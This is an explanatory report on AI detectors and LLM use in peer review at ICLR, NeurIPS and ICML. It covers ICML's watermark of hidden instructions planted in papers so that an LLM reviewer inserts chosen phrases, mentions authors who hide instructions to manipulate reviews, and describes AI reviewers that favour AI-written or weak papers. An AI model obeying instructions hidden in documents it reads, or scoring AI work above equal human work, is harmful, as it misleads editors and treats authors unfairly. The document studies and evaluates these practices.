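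Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, warned users in December 2026 not to think of the detector as perfectly accurate. *팬그램 CEO, 사람 글 오탐은 1만 건에 1건이지만 혼합 글은 65.17%만 맞혔다* (송, 2026) reports that in the company's own tests, Pangram correctly labelled only 65.17% of texts that mixed human and AI writing, calling nearly 28% human and about 7% fully AI-generated. Spero accepted that Pangram can overestimate AI's share of a text, but argued that people also tend to underestimate how much AI has influenced what they submit. Such underestimation is plausible for a reviewer who has worked through several drafts with a chatbot.

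Newer detectors may be better at distinguishing reviews polished with AI from reviews written by it. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) built detectors for scientific text and tested them on the reviews that Saha and colleagues had collected. Pruthi worked on both studies. The first detectors, which had only two categories, human and AI, labelled about 17% to 42% of the polished reviews as AI-generated. Later detectors, trained with a separate category for polished text, labelled at most 2.3% of them as AI-generated and still caught at least 90% of the reviews an LLM had written.

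The new detectors also flagged none of the 468 human reviews. This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to establish a very low error rate. A detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human reviews would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of 468. At a conference with 75,000 human reviews, that detector would wrongly flag about 450.

In any month, the detectors classed at most 1.1% of passages from recent research papers as AI-polished but up to 31.1% as AI-generated. Huang and colleagues suggest that researchers now commonly let AI do more than polish. Real polishing may also look different from the single rewrite used to train the detectors. Huang and colleagues did not trust the polished category enough to use it in their public demonstration, so they merged it with human text there.

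### How many flags would be wrong?

An area chair cannot work out how likely a flagged review is to be human-written from the detector's false positive rate alone, because that likelihood also depends on how many human-written and AI-generated reviews the conference receives.

Even when a detector's accuracy stays the same, the share of its flags that are wrong depends on how many reviews AI generated and how many it only polished. Suppose a conference permits polishing and runs Pangram on 10,000 reviews, of which AI generated 2,000 and polished another 3,000. At the rates in the study, Pangram would flag about 1,966 AI-generated reviews and 93 polished ones, so 93 of its 2,059 flags, or 5%, would be wrong. If AI instead generated 200 reviews and polished 5,000, Pangram would flag about 197 AI-generated reviews and 155 polished ones, and 44% of its 352 flags would be wrong.

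| Reviews in the conference | Detector | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 AI-generated, 3,000 polished, 5,000 human | Pangram | 1,966 | 93 | 5% |
| 2,000 AI-generated, 3,000 polished, 5,000 human | GPTZero | 1,916 | 152 | 7% |
| 200 AI-generated, 5,000 polished, 4,800 human | Pangram | 197 | 155 | 44% |
| 200 AI-generated, 5,000 polished, 4,800 human | GPTZero | 192 | 218 | 53% |

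If A is the number of AI-generated reviews and P the number of polished ones, the share of Pangram's flags that are wrong is 0.031P / (0.983A + 0.031P). Half of the flags are wrong when there are about 32 polished reviews for every AI-generated one.

*Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) gives a similar example with 20,000 submissions and a detector that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent authors. If 5% of authors break the rule, the detector flags 800 violators and 190 innocent authors. If only 1% do, it flags 160 violators and 198 innocent authors, so most of the authors it flags are innocent.

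Given how many ICML reviewers admitted to forbidden uses, a large AI conference probably has closer to 2,000 AI-generated reviews in 10,000 than 200. But if a rule deters people from generating reviews, a larger share of the remaining flags will be wrong. Even in the 2,000 case, 5% of flags are wrong. Those are 93 reviews whose writers followed the rules, and the organisers cannot tell from the flags which ones they are.

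### The 21% estimate for ICLR 2026

The widely repeated claim that AI generated 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 comes from Pangram. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), a post on the company's blog, reported that its software had classed 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated. Naddaf, in Nature, put the total number of reviews at 75,800. Pangram also found some sign of AI in more than half of the reviews.

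Emi checked the software on reviews from ICLR 2022, written before ChatGPT existed. It wrongly detected light AI editing in about 1 in 1,000 of them and heavy AI editing in about 1 in 10,000, and it classed none as fully AI-generated. This is good evidence that few of the 15,899 reviews came from people who had not used AI at all. But the check does not measure how often the software mistakes an AI-polished review for a fully AI-generated one, because nobody had polished the 2022 reviews with ChatGPT.

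Pangram also profits if people believe that AI-generated reviews are common and that its software can find them. Emi's post ends by calling on conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection, and the company's sales page, *AI Detector*, advertises accuracy above 99.9%. This financial interest is a good reason to prefer error rates that outsiders have measured, but it does not make the count wrong, and Pangram published its results for each review so that others could inspect them.

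Saha and colleagues argue that the 21% probably includes many reviews with substantial human input. Their own figures suggest that careful polishing explains little of it. If reviewers had carefully polished 30% of ICLR's reviews, Pangram would have mislabelled about 3% of those as AI-generated, adding only about one percentage point to the total. Notes expanded by an LLM could explain far more. If 10% of the reviews had begun as such notes, Pangram would have labelled almost all of them AI-generated, accounting for about nine of the 21 points.

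Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. Emi argues that scores should have been about the same if AI had only rephrased people's opinions, and inferred that reviewers were handing over their judgement as well as their wording. This is some evidence against the idea that most of the flagged reviews were merely polished, but scores could also be higher because more lenient reviewers are more likely to use AI. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* notes that earlier analyses had found AI-generated reviews to be harsher, and that Pangram seemed to have missed some obvious cases.

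The 21% is therefore probably a reasonable estimate of the share of reviews that were mostly written by AI. It is likely too high for the share that contained no human judgement. It is an even worse measure of how many reviewers broke a rule, since ICLR allowed disclosed LLM use.

Saha and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate, published in 2024, that LLMs had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for four AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024. That estimate measured the share of text and included human reviews that AI had altered, so we can't tell how fast the practice grew by comparing it with the 21%.

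### The position papers that NeurIPS rejected

In 2026, NeurIPS used Pangram to enforce a limit on AI use in its position-paper track, which is for papers that argue for a view. Authors had to write their papers substantially themselves and could use AI only for copy-editing or similar changes. In June, NeurIPS rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, and asked for evidence that another 123 had followed the rule (NeurIPS, 2026).

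Pangram divides a long text into passages, called windows, and classifies each one separately. A paper's score is the percentage of its windows that Pangram flags. At the default window size of 250 to 350 words, 28.2% of the papers scored 100%. But Pangram can flag a whole window when AI wrote only part of it, so the chairs switched to windows of about 100 words. Only 2.2% of the papers then scored 100%. The chairs based their decisions on the results from these smaller windows and on other evidence.

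| Windows flagged | Other grounds | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | 77 | Rejected |
| At least 80% | An author had several solo papers, at least one of them over 80%, or another rejected paper | 79 | Rejected |
| At least 50% | The authors denied using AI or did not declare it | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Asked for evidence |

A single detector error matters more in a review than in a paper. The reviews in Saha and colleagues' study averaged about 350 words, so most fitted into a single window, and one mistake was enough to misclassify the whole review. A 6,000-word paper has about 60 windows of 100 words. If Pangram wrongly flagged 3.1% of polished windows at random, it would flag about two of the 60, and the chance that it would flag 30 would be negligible.

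But the errors may not be random. If an author's style causes Pangram to misclassify one paragraph, it may do the same throughout the paper. In the extreme case, Pangram would flag nearly every window in about 3% of polished papers and none in the rest. Saha and colleagues have no data on how strongly errors within a paper are correlated, and they warn against applying their 3% figure to whole papers in either direction.

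The length of a text can greatly affect a detector's result, as deBoer (2026) shows in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*. Pangram labelled about 300 words of an old deBoer essay as 100% AI-written with high confidence, but labelled the whole 5,000-word essay, including the same passage, as 100% human. deBoer says no AI was involved. One essay cannot establish an error rate, but a typical review is about as long as the flagged passage.

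The chairs tested their method on 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, and none reached 50%, although that test used the larger windows. They also had GPT-5.5 alter ten human passages in different ways, and Pangram flagged none of the permitted changes. Ten passages are too few to rule out an error rate of 20%. The chairs also tested only GPT-5.5, and in Saha and colleagues' study, Pangram made the fewest mistakes on text that an earlier OpenAI model had polished.

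Some of the additional grounds were stronger than others. If Pangram wrongly flags one paper because of its author's style, it will probably wrongly flag others by that author, so a second flagged paper adds less evidence than it seems to. The lower threshold for authors who denied using AI is easier to defend. An innocent author would also deny it, but a denial rules out permitted polishing as an explanation for the flags, and Pangram very rarely flags text written without AI.

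The 123 authors could appeal by supplying a version history that showed what they had written before and after using AI. They also had to show that AI had added no new substance and that they had checked its edits. The 178 whose papers NeurIPS rejected outright could not normally appeal. The chairs argued that authors who use AI extensively should keep records, since the research community should not have to sort out borderline cases. This would have been fairer if the rule had told authors to keep records.

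### What a flag can justify

Detectors are most useful for estimating how much AI-generated text there is across all of a conference's reviews. Organisers can correct the total for known error rates without deciding which flags are wrong. They need those rates for reviews that AI polished or expanded from notes, as well as for human-written ones, and should publish the estimate as a range if they do not have them.

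A flag can also be a good reason to look more closely at a review. If an area chair responds by checking the criticisms against the paper, a false flag takes some time but does little harm to the reviewer. ICLR used detectors this way in 2026 and required two of them to agree.

Requiring two detectors to agree helps only if they make different mistakes. If errors by Pangram and GPTZero were unrelated, both would mislabel the same AI-polished review about 0.1% of the time, or three times in 3,000 reviews, compared with about 100 for one detector alone. But both made the fewest errors on text polished by GPT-5 and the most on text polished by Qwen, so the real improvement is probably smaller.

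Organisers also have to keep the reviews they check confidential, and pasting one into a public detector can breach that confidentiality just as pasting it into ChatGPT can. NeurIPS's agreement with Pangram required the company to retain none of the text it checked.

A flag from a detector should not be enough to punish a reviewer, because detectors estimate who wrote the words and most rules concern what the reviewer did. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia compare a reviewer who writes a full assessment and has an LLM correct the English with one who uploads a confidential paper to a chatbot but writes every word of the review. A detector is more likely to flag the first reviewer, even though only the second broke the rules.

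A detector score such as 0.87 gives an accused reviewer no claim to rebut. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia want organisers to state what they tested, what kind of text they used to set the threshold, and how often the test is wrong. Organisers should also decide, before they see any cases, how many false accusations they will tolerate, so that they don't choose a threshold because it catches a convenient number of people.

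Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia propose increasingly serious steps, from a request for clarification to a structured disclosure, a human investigation and then a penalty. Each step requires stronger evidence than the one before, and a detector's report is never enough to justify a penalty. Similarly, *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* does not suggest that editors should reject a paper merely because its prose seems AI-generated.

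Higher standards of proof will let some guilty reviewers escape. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers who broke the rules may use published error rates to claim innocence. A conference can look for evidence that doesn't depend on writing style, such as an invented reference, a chatbot's greeting left in the text, or the hidden-instruction watermark that ICML used in 2026. It can also ask the reviewer for an early draft, though an honest reviewer may not have kept one. If it asks the reviewer to explain a criticism, a dishonest reviewer may have studied the chatbot's argument well enough to defend it.

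## What ICML 2026 found when it policed, tested and surveyed its reviewers

ICML 2026 hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers, and an LLM that followed them left chosen phrases in the review. This let the organisers catch some of the reviewers who broke the conference's ban on LLMs without judging their writing style. The organisers also randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to different rules on LLM use, and later surveyed reviewers anonymously about what they had done. Depending on the measure, between 1.5% and nearly half of the reviews written under the ban showed signs of AI use.

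### Who reviewed under which policy

Agarwal and colleagues wanted people to assess the papers, but they also wanted to accommodate reviewers who already worked with AI and to respect authors who did not want an LLM reading their work. In November 2025, they surveyed past reviewers. The first survey, which 150 of 1,100 people answered, offered two policies that both allowed some LLM use. Several respondents asked why a complete ban was not an option. The second survey offered a ban and a permissive policy. Of the 74 people who replied, about 40% strongly preferred the ban for their own reviewing and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. About half would have required the ban for reviews of their own papers.

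ICML adopted two policies, a conservative one that banned LLMs and a permissive one that allowed them only for understanding papers and polishing text. Reviewers under the permissive policy also could not ask an LLM for questions for the authors. Under both policies, ICML expected reviewers to read the whole body of the paper themselves.

Authors said whether they required the conservative policy for their paper or would allow the permissive one. Reviewers said which policy they preferred, or that they would accept either. The table shows the main-track choices reported by Kim and colleagues.

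| Who chose | Conservative | Permissive | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of 23,918 papers | 7,041 (29.4%) required it | Not offered as a requirement | 16,877 (70.6%) |
| 16,824 reviewers | 2,726 (16.2%) preferred it | 5,711 (33.9%) preferred it | 8,387 (49.9%) |

Far fewer reviewers asked for the ban than the 40% in the second survey, which had 74 respondents and so was a weak basis for prediction.

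ICML gave each reviewer one policy for all of their papers. Papers whose authors required the conservative policy, which banned AI use, went only to reviewers under that policy. Other papers could have reviewers under either policy. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the conservative one. But most reviewers who would accept either policy worked under the conservative one, as did 486 reviewers whom area chairs recruited later. In all, 63.0% of reviewers worked under the conservative policy.

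The organisers expected reviewers to be less hostile to this ban than to earlier ones because they had largely opted in. But a reviewer could end up under the ban because a co-author wanted it, since authors who required the ban also had to accept it as reviewers.

### Two phrases out of 170,000

*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to identify LLM-written reviews without making assumptions about how people write. ICML based its hidden-instruction watermark on this method. The watermark is text hidden in a paper's file, instructing an LLM to include chosen phrases in its review.

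The organisers compiled a dictionary of about 170,000 phrases. For each paper, they drew two at random and hid an instruction in the paper to use both in the review. Software then searched the paper's reviews for the phrases. If both appeared in a review, a person read it to rule out innocent explanations, such as a reviewer who had noticed the instruction and was reporting it.

A reviewer who had not used an LLM could still write both phrases by coincidence. To see how unlikely this is, count the pairs that ICML could have drawn. There are 170,000 choices for one phrase and 169,999 for the other, and the order does not matter:

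170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14.45 billion pairs

If a human-written review contains exactly two phrases from the dictionary, the chance that they are the two ICML drew for that paper is 1 in 14.45 billion. A review with m dictionary phrases contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so eight phrases make 28 pairs and raise the chance of a match to about 1 in 516 million.

ICML had about 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy, and each had some chance of being falsely flagged by coincidence. Adding up these chances gives an upper limit on the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false flag.

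| Dictionary phrases in every review | Pairs per review | Chance of any false flag in 53,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 in 270,000 |
| 8 | 28 | 1 in 9,700 |
| 20 | 190 | 1 in 1,400 |

Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of any false flag at 1 in 10,000, which is consistent with an average of about 28 pairs of dictionary phrases per review. A single hidden phrase would have made false flags much more likely. If every review contained eight dictionary phrases, each review would have had 8 chances in 170,000 of matching, and ICML could have expected two or three false flags.

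These figures do not depend on anyone's writing style, because ICML drew the phrases at random. Rao and colleagues prove this by considering a human-written review that contains k of the N possible watermarks. Each watermark was equally likely to be drawn, so the chance that the review contains the right one is k/N, whichever k it contains. The watermark therefore poses no extra risk to someone who naturally writes like an LLM, whom an ordinary detector might flag repeatedly. When Rao and colleagues applied their tests to more than ten thousand reviews, they got no false flags.

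A match is strong evidence that an LLM read the PDF and that some of its output ended up in the review. It does not show whether the LLM judged the paper or only tidied the reviewer's prose. The ban forbade both uses. The permissive policy let a reviewer upload the paper and have an LLM polish the review, so a match under that policy did not prove a violation. The same test flagged about 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews written under the permissive policy, and ICML took no action over them.

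ICML's tests shortly before the submission deadline succeeded more than 80% of the time with most models, though the watermark catches only careless use.

### The 497 rejected papers

ICML flagged 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs. That was about 1% of all reviews and 1.5% of those under the conservative policy. Of the 506 people, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration, and ICML rejected all 497 of those papers. There were more papers than people because one author can be the reciprocal reviewer for several submissions. Agarwal and colleagues first announced that the 497 papers belonged to all 506 reviewers, then corrected this about a week later.

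ICML also deleted the flagged reviews. It removed 51 people from the reviewer pool, along with all of their reviews, because more than half of their reviews had been flagged. The other 455 had at least half of their reviews left in the system. Some of them may have used an LLM for only one paper, while others may have used one for every review and been caught once or twice.

The penalties also harmed people who had broken no rules. Co-authors lost papers, and area chairs had to find replacement reviewers. Some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews, so that work was wasted. The organisers warned that reviewers who lost their own papers might stop responding.

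Some of the people ICML caught wrote to the organisers to accept responsibility. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, as saying that researchers expressed "overwhelming support". Shah helped invent the method, so he is not a neutral judge of its reception, but respondents to the later survey also praised it.

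NeurIPS hid similar instructions in its 2026 submissions to enforce a rule against uploading them to chatbots. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover who reviewed for the conference, objected to "treating your reviewers as suspects". This objection is weaker against ICML, because its reviewers had explicitly agreed to the ban and the watermark was publicly known for almost the entire review period.

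A more practical problem is that reviewers can penalise a paper for a hidden instruction that its authors did not plant. Auer found an instruction in a paper, assumed that the authors had hidden it to manipulate the review, and at first rejected the paper. The mistake was reasonable, because some authors do hide such instructions. Auer withdrew the objection after finding an instruction in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss the matter online. The NeurIPS organisers told only the reviewers who contacted them not to penalise the papers, and a reviewer who made the same assumption as Auer might never have contacted them.

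Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same instruction in all four NeurIPS papers she reviewed. The Transmitter gives "This work addresses the central challenge" as one of the phrases, which a person could easily write. The NeurIPS organisers would not discuss the details. If they reused common phrases across papers, ICML's calculation does not apply to NeurIPS's flags, because it depends on drawing phrases at random for each paper from a very large dictionary.

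### The randomised trial

ICML randomised some policy assignments to gather evidence for future rules and to monitor whether one policy led to systematically different scores, in which case the programme chairs would compensate. The trial respected all stated requirements, so ICML could randomise only papers and people that were open to either policy.

Of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy, ICML switched a random 10% (1,686) to the conservative policy and left the other 15,191 under the permissive one. Kim and colleagues then compared how the two groups fared.

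Two problems weaken this comparison. Papers left under the permissive policy could still have some reviewers who worked under the ban, which would make any difference harder to detect. The switched papers also could not be assigned reviewers who had asked for LLM help, so the two groups differed in their reviewers as well as their rules.

ICML therefore randomised reviewers too, using those who would accept either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one. It assigned 1,008 to the conservative policy and 912 to the permissive policy. Because 940 papers had at least one reviewer from each group, Kim and colleagues could compare reviews of the same paper by similar people under different rules.

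| Outcome | Papers switched to conservative | Papers left permissive | Same paper: permissive minus conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | |
| Mean score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 | +0.002 |
| Reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 | +0.004 |
| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | +199 |
| Area chairs' quality rating, from -2.5 to 2.5 | -0.05 | +0.03 | -0.007 |

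The policies made almost no difference to papers' acceptance rates or scores. Chance could easily explain the half-percentage-point gap in acceptance rates, although even samples this large cannot rule out a real difference of two points. The estimate for scores is more precise. In the same-paper comparison, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores ran from -0.067 to +0.071, so a large average effect is very unlikely.

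In the comparison of papers, reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, a difference of 250 characters, or roughly 40 words. Area chairs rated these reviews slightly higher, but the advantage halved when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length. In the same-paper comparison, where 560 papers had the necessary ratings, the advantage disappeared. These results offer little evidence that allowing LLMs produced better reviews.

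### What equal scores can hide

The trial compared policies, and it does not show that AI use has no effect on scores, because many reviewers under the ban used an LLM anyway and some under the permissive policy did not.

Suppose that using an LLM raises the score a reviewer gives by d points. If everyone under the permissive policy used one and nobody under the ban did, the average scores of the two groups would differ by d. If the share of users differs by only 10 percentage points, the averages differ by only a tenth of d. In general:

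difference in average scores = difference in the share of users × d

The answer therefore depends on how much the policy changed reviewers' use of LLMs. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy and 22.5% under the conservative policy reported using an LLM, a gap of 69 percentage points. If that gap also held in the trial, LLM use probably did not change scores by more than about 0.10 points per review on average, because a larger effect would have pushed the difference in scores beyond 0.07.

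Pangram's results suggest a much smaller gap in AI use between the two groups. Kim and colleagues ran it on 500 reviews from each randomised group, and it classed 48.2% of reviews under the conservative policy and 35.4% under the permissive policy as human-written. If the policy changed the share of AI users by only those 12.8 percentage points, the trial might miss an effect of LLM use that raised or lowered scores by about half a point. Papers' average scores typically varied by about 0.7 points, so a half-point shift from every reviewer would decide many borderline cases.

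Kim and colleagues rightly point out that reviewers cannot have simply ignored the policy, because it changed how much they used LLMs. The trial also did not isolate particular uses. The permissive policy newly allowed help with reading and wording, which should rarely alter a verdict. Both policies forbade reviewers to hand over their judgement. A reviewer who was going to let a chatbot assess the paper may have done so under either policy. If so, both groups would contain the same number of such reviews, and the groups' scores would match however distorted those reviews were.

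The equal averages are encouraging for organisers who want to let willing reviewers ask an LLM about a proof or use it to correct their English. They provide very little evidence about what happens to a paper when an LLM writes its review. They also don't show whether the reviews were accurate, because the trial measured quality only by area chairs' ratings, and an area chair can be impressed by a fluent review that is wrong.

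### What reviewers admitted

The survey ran from July 5 to 19, 2026, more than two months after authors received their decisions. Kim and colleagues collected 1,486 valid responses, 1,311 of them from reviewers. Of those reviewers, 50.5% said they had used an LLM at some point in the process.

Of the 732 reviewers who said they had worked under the conservative policy, 165 (22.5%) admitted using an LLM. Of the 425 under the permissive policy, 155 (36.5%) admitted at least one use that it forbade. The most common was asking for feedback, questions or edge cases to raise, at 24.2%, and 16.2% had an LLM draft an outline or parts of the review. The higher figure under the permissive policy does not mean that its reviewers were less honest. The survey counted any LLM use as a violation under the conservative policy but only certain uses under the permissive one, where far more reviewers used LLMs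 at all.

Reviewers usually blamed their workload or unclear limits on LLM use. Confusion is more plausible under the permissive policy, which listed allowed and forbidden tasks, than under a rule that banned LLMs entirely. ICML also showed each reviewer their policy in their console on the reviewing site and on every paper. One reviewer was uneasy because they did not feel they completely owned their review.

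The respondents were about 7% of ICML's reviewers, and strong reviewers were overrepresented. Of those who answered a question about awards, 41.0% had received ICML's Gold award, compared with 25% of all reviewers. Kim and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and the rates changed little, to 23.3% and 35.9%. This could not correct for other differences between respondents and non-respondents. The organisers also excluded anyone they had caught breaking the LLM policy from the survey. Others who had broken the ban may have been reluctant to admit it, even anonymously, to a conference that had just rejected 497 papers for such violations.

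### Why the three measures disagree

Pangram found signs of AI use far more often than reviewers admitted to it. Kim and colleagues sampled 800 reviews across the combinations of paper and reviewer policies and weighted the results to represent the whole main track. Pangram classed only 52.2% of the reviews of conservative-policy papers as human-written (95% confidence interval 45.9% to 58.4%) and the rest as AI-generated or mixed.

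| Measure | Under the conservative policy | Under the permissive policy | What it registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 1.5% of reviews | 2.9% of reviews | Both hidden phrases in the submitted text |
| Survey | 22.5% of reviewers | 91.5% of reviewers | Any LLM use that a respondent remembers and admits |
| Pangram | 47.8% of reviews | 63.0% of reviews | Wording that looks at least partly AI-written |

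Pangram's figures go by the policy of the paper, so its permissive column includes some reviews by people who were under the ban.

The watermark's figure is so low partly because ICML designed the watermark for LLMs that work from the paper's PDF, while the most common use in the survey was polishing text that the reviewer had already written. The figure is also based on reviews, while the survey's is based on people. The 506 people whom ICML caught were between 4% and 5% of reviewers under the ban, which is still only about a fifth of the share who admitted using an LLM.

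The gap between the survey and Pangram is harder to explain because the survey counted people while Pangram counted reviews. Someone who used an LLM for one of six reviews counts as a user in the survey but contributes only one AI-assisted review. The share of reviews with AI wording should therefore be lower than the share of reviewers who used AI, unless those reviewers wrote many more reviews than everyone else. It was lower under the permissive policy, where nearly all reviewers reported using an LLM but Pangram found signs of AI in under two thirds of the reviews. This makes sense because some uses, such as asking what a term means, leave no trace in the text.

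Under the ban, by contrast, Pangram found signs of AI in more than twice the share of reviews that the survey would suggest. Reviewers who broke the ban had a reason to hide it, so some probably denied using an LLM and others probably ignored the survey.

Mistakes by Pangram could also contribute. The share it did not call human-written includes mixed reviews, and some of those may come from the grammar checkers that the ban tolerated. But even if every ICML reviewer had used Grammarly as heavily as Saha and colleagues did in their test, this would account for less than a quarter of the 47.8%. Pangram also tends to miss AI polishing, which would make its count too low. The true share of reviews that broke the ban is therefore probably above 22.5%, unless Pangram misjudges human writing from 2026 much more often than the older reviews it has been tested on.

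Reviewers who had asked for the conservative policy, which banned LLMs, kept to it better than those who had merely accepted it. Pangram classed 59.0% of the first group's reviews as human-written, compared with 47.4% for reviewers who would have accepted either policy and were assigned to this one. Still, about four in ten reviews by people who chose to work without LLMs showed signs of LLM use. Authors who had required the ban got little extra protection, since 50.6% of the reviews their papers received looked human-written.

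### Standing behind the review

In the survey, 83.7% of reviewers who used LLMs reported reading and checking the output "very carefully" or "extremely carefully", and 82.6% said they would stand behind every substantive claim in their reviews.

The remaining 17.4% would hesitate over at least some of what they had submitted, although ICML held every reviewer fully responsible for the content. Only reviewers who had used an LLM were asked this question. Some of the others would surely hesitate too, particularly about papers outside their field, so the figure does not show that LLMs made reviewers less sure of their claims.

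Reviewers also thought that LLMs had helped them. Of those surveyed, 76.3% reported spending less time, 76.2% reported writing better reviews, and 57.2% felt more confident in their evaluations. The trial gives some reason to doubt the gains in quality and confidence. Reviewers under the permissive policy stated almost exactly the same confidence on their review forms as those under the ban, and area chairs rated their reviews of the same papers no higher. The trial was weak evidence about LLM use itself, and it left out the people keenest on LLMs, who may have benefited most. Even so, reviewers cannot easily judge whether a review is better than the one they would have written without an LLM.

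Reviewing took longer with an LLM for 12.5% of users. Some reviewers who avoided LLMs had expected this. One area chair wrote that checking an LLM's work seemed "about as time consuming" as doing the job without it.

### What reviewers want next

Kim and colleagues asked reviewers and area chairs what LLMs should be allowed to do if everyone obeyed the rules. They most often chose the tasks that the permissive policy already allowed. They were much less willing to let an LLM draft part of a review, identify strengths and weaknesses, or assess a paper's originality and significance. Area chairs were more open than reviewers to having LLMs combine the points in several reviews, a task that takes up much of an area chair's time.

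The next survey question was whether people would want a different policy if some reviewers were going to break it. Of the 723 who answered, 315 said their preference would stay the same. Only 29 said it would change, and they were split between a complete ban and freer use. The rest described a policy without saying whether it differed from their earlier answer.

More respondents favoured official AI reviews than opposed them. When asked about a pilot of labelled AI reviews alongside human ones, 31.7% of respondents supported an opt-in service for authors, 22.2% supported AI reviews for every submission, 29.9% wanted none and 16.1% were unsure. Most of the 53.9% in favour wanted authors to have a choice, so support was weaker than that total suggests.

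Some respondents who admired the watermark still called it "already obsolete". Respondents asked for a private LLM hosted by the conference, worked examples of what reviewers may and may not do, and fewer papers per reviewer. Kim and colleagues also suggest a form where reviewers could describe their LLM use without stigma, such as using several prompts to check a theorem.

ICML could test whether workload drives reviewers to break the rules, as many of them said. It could randomly assign some reviewers three papers instead of six, then compare how often each group's reviews trigger the watermark or a detector flags them as AI-written. If the rates were the same, lighter loads would still be easier on reviewers, but organisers would need another way to reduce forbidden LLM use.

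## What can go wrong when AI systems review research about AI

An AI system can be connected to the subject of an AI paper it reviews, as it would not be with a chemistry paper. The paper may criticise the company that made the system, or claim that similar systems are safe. A similar system may also have written the paper. Researchers have good evidence that AI reviewers make the same mistakes as one another and that many are lenient towards weak papers. The evidence that they favour AI-written papers is mixed. Nobody appears to have tested whether they favour the companies that made them, and the possible harm to safety research is largely conjecture.

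### Do AI reviewers favour AI-written papers?

An AI system shows self-preference when it rates its own or similar systems' output above equally good human work. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from the group's own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it reports that on research tasks the models preferred their own output even to better human work.

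In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect in peer review, and they later updated the work with 2026 models. They took 100 papers submitted to ICLR and had an AI system write a new paper to match the keywords of each. DeepSeek models supplied the ideas and the text. The system predicted its experimental results because running the experiments would have cost too much. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers capped each predicted improvement at the one in the matching human paper. Three LLMs then reviewed both sets of papers on a scale from 1 to 10, with an average of 6 needed for acceptance.

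| AI reviewer | Average score: human papers | Average score: AI papers | Human paper won the pair | AI paper won the pair | Human papers accepted | AI papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 19% | 47% | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 19% | 42% | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 29% | 43% | 47% | 71% |

The gaps in average score are small, but many papers were close to the cut-off, so the acceptance rate for AI-written papers was 9 to 24 percentage points higher. DeepSeek's models wrote those papers, yet GPT-5.5 favoured them by about twice as many points as DeepSeek's own reviewer did. This looks more like a general preference for AI-written papers than a preference for work by the reviewer's own family of models.

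Li and colleagues then asked 13 annotators with graduate-level training in computer science to compare the papers in the 15 pairs where the AI reviewers had favoured the AI paper most. Two annotators judged each pair without knowing who had written the papers. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the AI paper in 33.3%.

Those percentages amount to 17 judgements against 10, with three ties. Annotators with no real preference would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The researchers also picked the pairs in which the AI reviewers were most likely to have overrated the AI paper, so the check is weak evidence about the other 85 pairs. A more worrying result, which doesn't depend on the annotators, is that each AI reviewer accepted more than half of the AI papers, although nobody had run the experiments described in them. Human reviewers might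 have missed this too, since a submission rarely gives them a way to check that an experiment took place.

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 real paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text an LLM had written, and counted a text as AI-assisted if the share was above 15%. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The 0.38-point difference looks like favouritism towards AI-assisted papers.

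Most of that apparent favouritism disappeared when Sharma and colleagues accounted for the papers' quality. AI-assisted reviews were lenient towards weak papers whether or not those papers were written with AI. AI-assisted papers were more often weak, making up 6.2% of the lowest-rated group and 2.2% of the highest.

AI-assisted papers can seem to get special treatment from AI-assisted reviewers when they don't. Suppose these reviewers add half a point to every weak paper, whether or not AI helped write it, and nothing to a strong one. If 80% of AI-assisted papers and 40% of human-written papers are weak, the AI-assisted papers gain 0.4 points on average and the human-written papers gain 0.2. The AI-assisted papers gain more only because more of them are weak.

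When Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, the extra leniency towards AI-assisted papers fell to 0.10 points, a gap that could be due to chance. They found no clear favouritism among accepted papers. A separate analysis did find some favouritism towards AI-assisted papers of middling quality. Each quality group contained few AI-assisted papers, so a small effect could have been missed.

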